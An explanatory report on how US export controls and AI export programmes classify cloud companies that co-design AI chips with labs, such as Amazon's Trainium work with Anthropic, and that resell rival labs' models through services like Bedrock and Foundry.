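# How national AI policy classifies cloud companies that design chips with AI labs and sell rival labs' models

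## What cloud companies and AI labs supply to each other

A cloud company rents out computing from its own data centres. The three largest, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are American. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Labs need more computing than almost any other kind of customer, and cloud companies want good models to sell, so they trade heavily with each other. Besides renting computing to a lab, a cloud company may now design a chip with the lab's help, own a stake in it, and sell its models in the same catalogue as rival labs' models.

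Governments regulate advanced chips, the data centres that hold them and the models that run on them. The United States restricts where the chips may go and also promotes American AI to countries it regards as friendly. A company that designs chips, runs data centres and sells models can be subject to several of these rules at once, and the rules may not be consistent with each other.

### One request, from application to chip

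Suppose a lawyer asks an AI assistant to summarise a lease. The lawyer types the request into an application, which may come from a software firm or from the lab that made the model, as ChatGPT comes from OpenAI. The application adds instructions and the text of the lease, then sends everything to the model.

The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which a lab produced by training. A computer must load the weights to run the model, and the cloud service supplies that computer. The service checks that the application has an account, finds a server with the weights already in memory, passes the text to it and meters the use. Cloud companies and labs have two common ways to arrange this. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the cloud company rents out computing power and the lab runs its own software on it. Under model hosting, the cloud company runs the lab's model in its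 data centres and sells access to it. The lawyer sees the same summary either way, but the application's maker buys from the lab under IaaS and from the cloud company under model hosting.

The server sits in a data centre, a building that supplies electricity, cooling and network connections to thousands of machines. Cloud companies own many of these buildings and lease others. Chips inside the server do the arithmetic. Nearly all of it is multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total, repeated billions of times for each fragment of a word in the reply. Most chip designers have no factory for making such chips, so they hire a contract manufacturer, usually TSMC of Taiwan.

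Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* gives Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Dell as examples of hardware suppliers, Amazon and Microsoft for cloud services, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for models. The list is a fair guide to what each company is best known for, but their roles overlap a good deal. Google has an assistant, a model, a cloud service, data centres and a chip design, so it can supply every step of the lawyer's request except the manufacture of the chip. Amazon and Microsoft also design AI chips and train their own models.

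Axios also lists data pipelines and labelling, the work of moving and annotating text, images or video. Much of this work happens while a lab is preparing to train a model, so the lawyer's question never passes through it. In July, the International Trade Administration (2026) also included data in its list of the US government's official layers for an export package, along with hardware, models, cybersecurity and applications. Those layers describe what a foreign buyer would need to obtain rather than the path of a request, and a cloud company's services can fall under most of them.

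### The roles a cloud company can hold

A cloud company can stand in at least seven relations to a lab. Money moves differently in each.

| Role | What the cloud company does | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Rents the lab computing for training and running models | The lab pays the cloud company |
| Chip supplier | Provides chips of its own design, usually by renting them out inside its data centres | The lab pays the cloud company |
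| Design partner | Lets the lab's engineers and workloads influence a chip that the cloud company owns, which is co-design | Depends on the contract |
| Investor | Buys a stake in the lab | The cloud company pays the lab |
| Reseller | Sells the lab's models to its own cloud customers | Those customers pay the cloud company, which shares the revenue with the lab |
| Customer | Uses the lab's models in its own products or for its own staff | The cloud company pays the lab |
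| Competitor | Sells its own models to buyers the lab also wants | Neither pays the other |

One company can hold several of these roles at once. Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic, as Axios notes, and both rent computing power to it. Google also competes with it directly through the Gemini models. Some of the money a cloud company invests in a lab can come back as payment for computing, so it is hard to judge from the size of a deal how much either side has gained.

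Each role also gives a cloud company different knowledge about a lab. A company that rents computing to a lab can see how much the lab uses. A company that designs chips with a lab may learn what the lab expects its next models to need, years before they exist, which would be valuable information to a competitor. Contracts and internal barriers can limit who sees this information, but they don't remove the incentive to use it.

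A hybrid relationship is an arrangement in which a cloud company works closely with one lab, for example on chips, while selling competing models. The phrase is a description, not a legal category. It is unrelated to "hybrid cloud", an older term for mixing private computing with rented computing, as when a bank keeps customer records on its own servers and rents extra capacity from Microsoft.

### What a legal classification does

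A legal classification puts a thing, a transaction or a company into a category that has consequences. Three kinds of consequence matter most for cloud companies.

The most familiar consequence of classification is a licence requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, may require exporters to get permission before shipping certain classes of chip to certain countries. Classification can also determine how hard that permission is to get. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a "presumption of denial" to case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a licence, but officials no longer started by assuming they should refuse it.

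A classification can also impose a duty to check customers. The same rule, in the text that the Federal Register posted for public inspection, includes a condition that the ultimate consignee, the party abroad that finally receives the chips, must use rigorous "Know Your Customer" procedures to keep unauthorized parties from reaching the chips remotely. Unlike a licence requirement, which concerns a single shipment, this duty is ongoing because a data centre operator takes on new remote customers all the time.

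Other classifications help companies sell abroad. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), groups of companies can propose a package of American AI for export. If the Commerce Department designates the package, US officials present it to foreign buyers and may give it priority advocacy. Companies have good reason to seek this designation and to avoid classifications that require a licence, so they will argue that they fit the definitions in one programme and fall outside those in another.

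None of these rules gives a company one label for all purposes. BIS can classify a chip that Amazon designed without deciding anything about Amazon's resale of models.

### The vocabulary of export control

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. The EAR cover most US-origin items anywhere in the world and some foreign-made goods, including certain chips made abroad with American design software or equipment. A chip shipped from a factory in Taiwan can therefore need US government permission even if it never enters the United States.

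Three kinds of movement count:

- An export sends an item out of the United States.
- A reexport sends it from one foreign country to another.
- An in-country transfer changes its user or use within a single foreign country.

Some controls depend on what the item is, and others on who will receive it or how they will use it. Even an ordinary chip can need a licence because of who will receive it.

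When an export control depends on the item, classification starts with the item's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, where the "3" stands for electronics and the "A" for physical equipment and components. Computers that contain such chips fall under 4A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) simplified 3A090 into two main paragraphs, ".a" and ".b", and added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine ECCNs to identify goods that belong under another code but meet the performance thresholds for advanced chips or computers. Without the ".z" paragraphs, exporters would have had to work out from a general phrase whether the same controls applied to, say, networking equipment containing a powerful chip.

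A licence is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for particular transactions. A licence exception is a standing permission that lets an exporter go ahead without applying if the transaction meets the published conditions. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) describes one example, License Exception Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA). Whether it applies depends on the item, the destination and the recipient, and it covers only items for which the exporter need not notify BIS beforehand.

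The destination part of the test uses lists called country groups. Group D:1 covers national-security concerns, D:4 covers missile-technology concerns, and D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. In the 2024 text, the ACA exception permits exports and reexports to countries in D:1 or D:4, except Macau and countries also in D:5, where it permits only in-country transfers.

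The same restriction applies to any recipient "headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent headquartered in," Macau or a D:5 country, which matters a great deal for cloud companies. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the chain of ownership. If a subsidiary of Amazon and a subsidiary of a Beijing firm each have a data centre on the same street in Abu Dhabi, the Beijing firm's subsidiary gets only the narrower permission under ACA because its ultimate parent is Chinese.

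The two tests together still leave a gap, because a person can use a chip without owning it or being near it. A company in Shanghai could rent time on the American-owned servers in Abu Dhabi, and neither the building's location nor its owner's nationality would reveal that. BIS issued a rule on such remote access in November 2026. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule also requires licences for five additional countries.

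### Measuring a chip

ECCN 3A090 depends on numbers, and the most important is total processing performance (TPP). The technical notes to 3A090 define it this way:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

MacTOPS is the most multiply-and-add steps the chip can theoretically perform per second, in trillions. The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each input to the multiplication, or in the longer input if their lengths differ. A chip with several processing units gets the sum of their scores, and a chip that can work at several bit lengths gets its highest score among them.

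A chip that can do 500 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 500 × 8, or 8,000. Many chips run about half as fast when the numbers are twice as long, so the same chip might manage 250 trillion steps on 16-bit numbers, and 2 × 250 × 16 is again 8,000. The formula includes bit length so that a designer can't make a chip look twice or half as powerful by quoting its speed at a different precision. For scale, the October 2023 rule put any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more under the stricter paragraph of 3A090.

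If a manufacturer's data sheet already counts the multiplication and the addition separately, it lists the same chip at 1,000 trillion operations per second, and doubling that figure would be a mistake. Some sheets also quote a higher speed that the chip reaches only by skipping zeros in the data, but TPP uses the speed without skipping.

According to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a licence applicant must state the aggregate TPP of each export item, which is the sum of the TPPs of all the chips in it. A server with eight of the chips above would have an aggregate TPP of 64,000.

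AI chips needed their own measure because an older one in the EAR, Adjusted Peak Performance, can underrate them. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines it as a count of additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, which suits a supercomputer that models weather or explosions. AI models mostly use much shorter numbers, so a chip could be excellent for AI and score poorly. TPP is also incomplete, because it measures peak arithmetic but not how fast a chip can fetch data from memory, which often limits how quickly a large model answers.

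### From "AI" to "SI"

American documents from late 2026 may also call AI "super intelligence" or "SI". On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that requires federal agencies to use these terms instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but old rules, contracts and grants keep their wording (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026).

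So far, only the name has changed. The lawyer Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the order borrows the existing statutory definition of AI, so "SI" covers the same systems. The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a definition for Congress. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" only for a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The official term has no such threshold, and an "SI chip" in a Commerce Department notice is an AI chip.

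Official names have changed unevenly from "AI" to "SI" (super intelligence). Companies applied to the American AI Exports Program earlier in the year, but it had become the American SI Exports Program by the time *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reported on the groups that Commerce had chosen. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* page (2026) has the new title above a picture still labelled "National AI Center". The Bureau of Industry and Security adopted the new term for its November announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A search needs both terms to find that announcement and the earlier documents, nearly all of which use only "AI".

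## How cloud companies and AI labs design chips together

When a cloud company and an AI lab design a chip together, the lab contributes its knowledge of what its models need. The cloud company owns the chip, employs the designers, books factory capacity and runs the data centres that will use the chips.

A lab's influence on a chip's design can be large or close to zero, and companies tend to call any big order a partnership, so the kind of evidence matters. An account of the lab's engineers working on a particular chip is good evidence of influence. A large purchase is weaker evidence, because a lab can rent a million chips without changing their design, although a supplier will probably listen to a customer that size. A joint statement about "collaborating" on chips is publicity unless someone explains what each company did.

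### From a lab's workload to a finished chip

Co-design starts with measuring how chips spend their time while a model trains. Engineers can record how long each chip spends on arithmetic and how long it waits for its memory or for other chips. The lab also pays for the time chips spend waiting, and a chip designer can use these measurements to decide what to change.

Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a model. A model with 100 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 100 gigabytes, and the chip has to read every weight once to produce one fragment of a word for one user. If its memory delivers 5 terabytes per second, the reading takes 20 milliseconds. The arithmetic is one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 200 billion operations. A chip with a TPP of 8,000 can do that in 0.2 milliseconds, so its arithmetic units would be idle 99% of the time.

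Serving many users together reduces memory reads per user, because the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. The memory speed a chip needs therefore depends on how many requests the lab handles together and how long they are, which a chip designer can't guess from outside the lab. The same problem now occurs in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well, so the lab has to generate a lot of text before it adjusts any weights.

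Large models don't fit on one chip, so engineers split each model across many chips connected by a network. The chips have to exchange intermediate results at nearly every step. In training, they also have to combine their updates to the weights before the next step can begin, so one slow connection can delay thousands of chips. How a lab splits its models determines which chips need fast links to each other.

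The lab and the chip designer also work together on number formats. A 4-bit number needs half the memory and half the network traffic of an 8-bit one, and chips can usually calculate with it faster. But it is less precise, and rounding errors can ruin a training run. The lab tests which parts of a model work with shorter formats, and the designer can then give more of the chip to circuits for those formats.

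Amazon's plans for its Trainium4 chip involve all of these choices. According to NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3*, the targets are at least six times Trainium3's speed on 4-bit numbers, three times its speed on 8-bit numbers, four times its memory bandwidth and twice its memory capacity. Trainium4 will also work with Nvidia's system for linking chips. Memory bandwidth is due to rise more than 8-bit speed, which makes sense if customers' chips spend much of their time waiting for memory. The targets alone don't show who asked for them.

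The chip team learns about a lab's findings largely from the people who write kernels, the small programs that control how a chip carries out one operation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. Kernel writers soon notice if an instruction is slow or missing. The chip company may be able to fix its software within weeks, but a change to the circuits has to wait for a later chip because the design is final after tape-out, when the designers send it to the factory.

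The contract determines who owns the chip design, and a lab that suggests changes doesn't normally become an owner. The project also needs a committed buyer, because factories and memory makers want orders long before the chips bring in any revenue. A lab's commitment to use a chip for years can therefore matter as much to the project as its engineers' advice.

### Anthropic's work on Amazon's Trainium

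Amazon's AI chips come from Annapurna Labs, an Israeli startup that Amazon bought in 2015 for $350 million, according to Semafor. Amazon says Annapurna's hardware and software engineers work together at every stage from chip design onwards, so a complaint about a kernel can reach the relevant engineers quickly.

Among outside labs, Anthropic has the best-documented role in this work. In April 2026 Amazon said that Anthropic gives Annapurna direct feedback from training its Claude models, and that the two engineering teams communicate almost every day. They discuss everything from small optimisations to "high-level architectural decisions" for future chips. For Trainium3, Anthropic gave direct input on training speed, latency (the delay before a result arrives) and energy efficiency, according to a CNBC report cited in Data Centre Magazine's *AWS*.

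Amazon has a commercial reason to advertise Anthropic's role, since other customers may trust a chip more if a frontier lab helped to shape it. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports a detail that is stronger evidence of that role because it is less flattering to Amazon. A Trainium3 chip has several cores, and a software setting determines how many of them a programmer treats as one. At launch, Amazon planned to support only groups of one or two, which suit the expert kernel writers at Amazon and Anthropic. Most researchers would prefer groups of eight, which Amazon didn't plan to support until mid-2026. Amazon seems to have put its most expert users first and made the chip harder for everyone else to adopt. But its own engineers wanted the same setting, so Anthropic's preference alone doesn't explain the choice.

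Anthropic's input on Trainium is well documented, but its extent is unclear. In its April account, Amazon doesn't name any feature added at Anthropic's request.

Amazon keeps the intellectual property in Trainium and decides how to manufacture it, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *Anthropic进入定制AI芯片研发阶段，三星、微软等成为潜在合作伙伴* (2026). TSMC makes Trainium3 (daily.dev, *An exclusive tour of Amazon’s Trainium lab*). Because Amazon owns the design, it can rent the chip to anyone. Anthropic's engineers help improve the chip, and Amazon presents their feedback as a benefit to its other customers. One of those customers is Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, which planned to buy 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

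Anthropic is also the chip's biggest user. It said in April that it was training and serving Claude on more than one million Trainium2 chips. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium chips across three generations, by daily.dev's count, so Anthropic was using more than two-thirds of them. That would give Anthropic some influence over the chip's design even without the daily calls.

Nearly half a million of those chips went into Project Rainier, a cluster that Amazon built with Anthropic. A cluster is a set of chips linked closely enough to work on one job. Amazon says that Rainier was the largest AI cluster in the world when it launched, and that Anthropic uses it both to train Claude and to run it for customers. A single Trainium2 was less powerful than Nvidia's best chips, and Semafor says Amazon is betting on designing whole data centres around the chip. In 2025 SemiAnalysis found that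 Amazon was using the same air-cooled building layout as five years earlier, which probably helped it to build fast. It also found that Amazon had well over a gigawatt of capacity for Anthropic close to completion.

Until now, customers have been able to use Trainium chips only through AWS. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) report in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that Amazon will start selling Trainium3 outside AWS next year. Buyers could then own the chips and keep them in their own buildings, and Amazon would sell hardware, as Nvidia does, as well as rent out computing. Annapurna left AWS in a reorganisation in December 2025, and its head now reports directly to Amazon's chief executive.

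### What Amazon pays in and what comes back

The two companies signed their current agreement in April 2026. Anthropic gets computing capacity that can draw up to 5 gigawatts of electricity, with nearly 1 gigawatt due by the end of 2026. Each company pays the other large sums.

| Payment | From | To | Amount | Timing or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier investments | Amazon | Anthropic | $8 billion | Before April 2026 |
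| New investment | Amazon | Anthropic | $5 billion | At once |
| Possible further investment | Amazon | Anthropic | Up to $20 billion | Depends on "certain commercial milestones" |
| Spending on AWS technology | Anthropic | Amazon | More than $100 billion | Over ten years |

Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic so far, and the total could reach $33 billion. Anthropic may well spend some of that money at AWS, and critics call such deals circular. The figures only partly support this criticism, because even if Anthropic spent all $33 billion at AWS, it would still need at least $67 billion from elsewhere to meet its commitment. Spread evenly, that commitment is a little over $10 billion a year, so the $5 billion that Amazon paid in April would cover about six months.

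Anthropic's sales could cover the rest. In April, Anthropic put its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at more than $30 billion. The AWS commitment would take about a third of that each year, before Anthropic paid for other computing, staff and other expenses.

The $100 billion is revenue for Amazon, not profit, because Amazon has to pay for the chips, buildings and electricity. Amazon also holds a stake in Anthropic, which could end up worth more or less than Amazon paid. The $100 billion is a minimum, and the 5 gigawatts is a maximum that will be delivered in stages, so the ratio of $20 billion per gigawatt isn't a price.

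Neither company's announcement gives a yearly schedule for the spending or the consequences if Anthropic falls short. Both also omit the milestones for the $20 billion, the price of computing time, and the size of Amazon's stake, so outsiders can't tell whether part of the investment is in effect a discount. If Amazon charges more for computing and invests the difference, Anthropic has the same cash as it would with a lower price and a smaller investment, but Amazon reports more revenue and owns more shares.

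Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that Amazon's filings mention its deal with Anthropic only as an "amended commercial arrangement" included in a larger total. The April announcements don't mention any limit on how Amazon may use what it learns from Anthropic's engineers, though the contract may contain one.

### Google's TPUs

Google has designed its own AI chips, called TPUs (tensor processing units), for about a decade. It makes versions for training models and for inference (running finished models). Its lab, Google DeepMind, trains the Gemini models on TPUs. The people who know the workload and the people who design the chips all work for Google, so they can share plans without a contract, and Google clearly owns the result. The lab and the chip team cooperate closely, but they don't have a hybrid relationship.

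Google also supplies TPUs to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Google's Gemini. In April 2026 Anthropic announced an agreement for more TPUs with Google and Broadcom, an American chip company that helps turn Google's designs into products. Anthropic said it runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, TPUs and Nvidia chips, and matches each job to the hardware that suits it best. It also said Amazon remained its main cloud provider and training partner.

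Estimates of this deal's size differ. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts it at 5 gigawatts, while the investment site inter.capital gives about 3.5 gigawatts for 2027 to 2031 at an undisclosed price. Huxiu reports that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion of TPUs through Broadcom by early 2026, and expects the figure to reach $42 billion in 2027.

On the evidence, Anthropic only buys TPUs in bulk. Its orders are enormous, but they aren't evidence of co-design, and Huxiu describes Anthropic as a customer with no part in designing the TPU. Huxiu's piece is a commentary, which is weak evidence that Anthropic has no role, and Google may well listen to such a large buyer. Still, nothing in the evidence about TPUs resembles Amazon's account of near-daily work on future chips.

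Anthropic's financing for TPUs adds another party. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a company created solely to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom would protect some of the lenders if the chips lost more value than expected. Augment had no public confirmation that the deal had closed. By August, Forkast News put Anthropic's total chip-lease debt of this kind at $71 billion. If these reports are right, Google designed the chips, a financing company owns them, and Anthropic uses them in data centres that need not be Google's.

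### OpenAI's chip with Broadcom

OpenAI went further and designed a chip that it owns. It has an agreement with Broadcom to develop and install 10 gigawatts of chips and network systems. When the companies announced the agreement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that OpenAI could build what it had learned from its models "directly into the hardware". OpenAI presented the first of these chips, an inference chip called Jalapeño, on 24 June 2026.

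OpenAI did the core design of its Jalapeño chip, and Broadcom contributed its knowledge of connectivity and other areas, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). TSMC manufactures the chip, as TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* notes, and the Canadian company Celestica builds the servers. OpenAI says it designed the chip around "the kernels, memory movement, networking, and serving patterns" that mattered most to it (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic would bring much the same priorities to Annapurna, but OpenAI made the design decisions itself.

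For *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) visited OpenAI's laboratory and watched its Jalapeño chip run their tests. The chip did more work per unit of electricity than Nvidia's Blackwell chips in almost every setting, and with DeepSeek R1, an openly available Chinese model, it produced over 700 word fragments per second for a single user. But OpenAI supplied all the figures, and the visitors did not run their full set of tests. They think Nvidia's newer Rubin is a fairer comparison, because it uses the same generation of memory and was already reaching customers while Jalapeño existed only as engineering samples.

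OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip went from design to production in nine months, whereas Shan and colleagues date the start of design work to the middle of 2024 and count about 16 months from hiring the first team members to tape-out. The two figures seem to start from different events. Shan and colleagues also saw the chip run several other companies' models well, and say that much of the press was wrong to describe it as specialised for OpenAI's models. A cloud company could therefore rent such a chip to OpenAI's rivals. For now OpenAI is keeping it for internal use, though Roach (2026), in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*, reports that the company has left open the possibility of a wider release.

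The evidence of a lab's influence on chip design is stronger for Jalapeño than for Trainium. But no cloud company owns Jalapeño, and it doesn't fit the definition of co-design used here.

An AI lab that designs its own chip may still need a cloud company's money to produce it. In May 2026, The Decoder's *Broadcom reportedly won't build OpenAI's custom chip unless Microsoft buys 40 percent* put the cost of the project's first phase at about $18 billion, citing The Information. Broadcom would finance production only if Microsoft promised to take about 40% of the chips, and Microsoft hadn't agreed. Sachin Katti, who manages computing at OpenAI, told colleagues that depending on Microsoft for this was "financially unattractive". Microsoft would put the OpenAI-designed chips in its data centres and rent them to OpenAI, according to Newsquawk's *OpenAI’s AI chip deal with Broadcom (AVGO) hits USD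 18bln financing snag*.

By June, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference* reported that Microsoft was "expected" to buy the 40%, which is less than a commitment. Broadcom predicted that Microsoft and other partners would be using the chip commercially by the end of the year.

In August OpenAI expected to install a limited number of Jalapeño systems in 2026 and more in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). It was well into developing a second version and had started planning a third. Jalapeño isn't meant for training new models, so OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia and others. In December, The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy* reported that OpenAI was in talks to install about 300 megawatts of the chips in a data centre it would lease from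 SB Energy, which the Japanese investor SoftBank controls. That is 3% of the 10 gigawatts in the agreement with Broadcom.

### Microsoft's rights to the OpenAI design

Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019 and has a licence to much of its intellectual property. The contracts are private, so readers can judge whether the licence includes Jalapeño only from two short public summaries.

Microsoft (2025) published the first summary in October. It separates "research IP", meaning confidential methods for developing models, from other IP. Microsoft's rights to research IP last until 2030 or until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), whichever comes first. Designs for data centre hardware are not research IP, and Microsoft "retains these non-Research IP rights". The only hardware that the summary excludes from Microsoft's rights is OpenAI's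 consumer hardware.

Microsoft's access to OpenAI's chip designs includes chips for data centre servers. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, confirmed this on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. Asked how much access Microsoft had to OpenAI's chip programme, he answered "All of it", and agreed that consumer hardware was the only exception. He said Microsoft would first build what OpenAI designed for OpenAI's own use, and then extend it.

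How long these rights last is less certain. investingLive (2025) reported that access to the chip research runs through 2030. But in Microsoft's summary, the 2030 limit applies to research IP, which excludes data centre hardware, and there is no separate end date for hardware. Lockwood, who went through the summary point by point, also found the line between the two kinds of IP unclear.

The companies amended their agreement in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) describes a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's IP "for models and products through 2032" and doesn't mention data centre hardware. SiliconANGLE (2026) calls this the second narrowing of Microsoft's access, but it discusses the loss of exclusivity and doesn't mention chip designs. Jalapeño might count as a product, or the hardware rights from October might still apply. The companies might also have dropped those rights without announcing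 it, though that would be an odd omission from a summary meant to provide "long-term clarity".

Microsoft can probably still use the design. It had broad rights in October 2025, and neither it nor OpenAI has announced that those rights have ended. The rights make Microsoft a licensee rather than the owner. OpenAI can license only what it owns, so Broadcom's contribution to the chip may need a separate agreement.

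There is much less evidence that Microsoft influenced the design. Nadella said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Microsoft gave OpenAI some intellectual property to get it started, and that the two companies had built supercomputers together, but he didn't connect these contributions to any part of the chip. The April announcement, which is publicity, mentions "collaborating on next-generation silicon" without further detail. Microsoft's documented roles are licensee and likely buyer. It could use what it learns from OpenAI's chip to improve its own chip line, Maia.

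### Anthropic's own chip

Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it also plans to develop its own custom chip, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026). Martindale's *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (2026) says the chip is for inference and that Samsung will reportedly manufacture it. Huxiu reports that Anthropic hired Clive Chan, a central member of OpenAI's Jalapeño team, to lead the project, and that it has held talks with Microsoft and the British startup Fractile about the use of chips.

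Anthropic's custom chip project is at an early stage. In November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude's Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering* (2026) reported that the team had 15 people and used Claude for part of the engineering. Success would give Anthropic a level of control over its chip that it doesn't have over Trainium. The company would still be bound to Amazon, because its ten-year commitment to AWS covers Trainium2 through Trainium4.

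## How one cloud sells competing labs' models

Anthropic helps Amazon improve its Trainium chips, and Amazon sells Anthropic's Claude models alongside OpenAI's GPT models in the catalogue of its Bedrock service. Bedrock lets customers' software send requests to many companies' models from one AWS account. Microsoft's equivalent is Foundry, and Google's is the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, whose catalogue is called Model Garden.

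Customers buy different labs' models from a cloud company's catalogue in much the same way. They pick a model, sign in with their existing cloud account and pay through their usual cloud bill. But depending on the model, either the cloud company or the lab may run it and investigate misuse.

### A request to Claude through Bedrock

Suppose the lawyer's application sends the lease to Claude through Bedrock. The first time the application's maker calls a non-Amazon model, Bedrock subscribes the maker to it in the background through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's shop for other companies' software. AWS says this can take up to 15 minutes and that requests may work in the meantime. From then on, AWS checks each request against the maker's permissions, runs the model and adds the cost to the maker's AWS bill.

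Anthropic delivers each finished model to AWS. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the Bedrock team keeps one "model deployment account" per lab in each region and copies the lab's software into it. Each account is a closed-off set of computing resources. The labs have no access to these accounts, so they can't see Bedrock's logs, the customers' prompts or the models' replies.

This protects customers from the labs but requires the labs to trust Amazon. Amazon holds working copies of Claude and GPT in accounts that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can enter, and it also trains its own models. Contracts presumably forbid Amazon from studying the copies, but a lab would have trouble detecting a breach.

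AWS staff can't normally read prompts either. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists the exceptions AWS makes for each model to catch misuse. For most OpenAI models, an automatic classifier flags some prompts and replies, and AWS keeps those for up to 30 days so that other software can examine them. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all prompts and replies for up to 30 days, and its staff may read any that the classifier flags. AWS can ask customers to explain suspicious use, and it may suspend those who break the terms or don't reply.

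Some labs make human review a condition of access to their models. AWS's *Data retention* lists Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 as the models that currently require it. Anthropic set this condition for Fable, but Amazon does the reviewing. Customers must turn on a setting that permits AWS's review, or Bedrock rejects their requests. The older Claude Opus 4.8 has no such condition, and AWS keeps none of its traffic. Bedrock still has an older setting that lets customers allow AWS to share content with the lab, but AWS says it currently shares nothing under that setting.

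Anthropic depends on Amazon to notice when someone misuses Claude on Bedrock. If a person splits a harmful project between Bedrock and Anthropic's own service, neither company might see all of it.

### Claude Platform on AWS

Since 11 May 2026, AWS customers have had another way to buy Claude. AWS (2026) introduced Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates while AWS handles sign-in and billing. In Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, a guide for developers, the company compares the two services:

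| | Claude in Amazon Bedrock | Claude Platform on AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | AWS | Anthropic |
| Data processor for prompts and replies | AWS | Anthropic |
| Company that sets usage limits | AWS | Anthropic |
| Arrival of new features | On Bedrock's schedule | Usually the same day as on Anthropic's own service |
| Sign-in | AWS | AWS |
| Billing | As an AWS service | Through AWS Marketplace |

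Anthropic recommends Bedrock to organisations that need AWS to be their only data processor, including some in regulated industries. A data processor is a company that handles data on a customer's behalf and has legal duties to protect it. Anthropic recommends its own platform to companies that want every Claude feature as soon as it appears, according to its *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*. The two services use separate pools of computing capacity, so a customer can subscribe to both and switch if one fails.

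Claude Platform on AWS did not necessarily run on AWS when it launched, and AWS and Anthropic told customers that their data would leave AWS's security boundary. For workspaces (separate project areas within a customer's account) created since 18 September 2026, Anthropic runs the models and stores the content on AWS infrastructure. For older workspaces, it may still use machines outside AWS.

Claude Platform on AWS comes close to infrastructure as a service, because Anthropic runs its own software on Amazon's machines. But AWS also checks the identity of Anthropic's customers and collects their payments, which a company renting out machines wouldn't ordinarily do. If a law gave duties to whoever operates a model, AWS would have those duties for Bedrock and Anthropic would have them for Claude Platform. Customers would get an AWS bill either way, and might not know which company had processed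 their data.

### Microsoft Foundry and Google Cloud

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on Azure, and customers' data stays within Azure's security boundary, InfoQ (2026) reports. By contrast, Anthropic both sells and operates Claude in Foundry, according to Microsoft documentation cited by Tech Wire Asia (2026). Microsoft also names Anthropic as the "SLA provider", the company that promises customers a certain level of service.

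According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, customers can choose whether Anthropic runs some Claude models on Azure's infrastructure or its own. In the Azure version, content that Anthropic's safety systems flag stays on Azure, where Anthropic reviews it. Only data without prompts or replies, such as classifier scores and billing records, goes to Anthropic's systems elsewhere. Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, are available only on Anthropic's own infrastructure, which may process data outside Azure.

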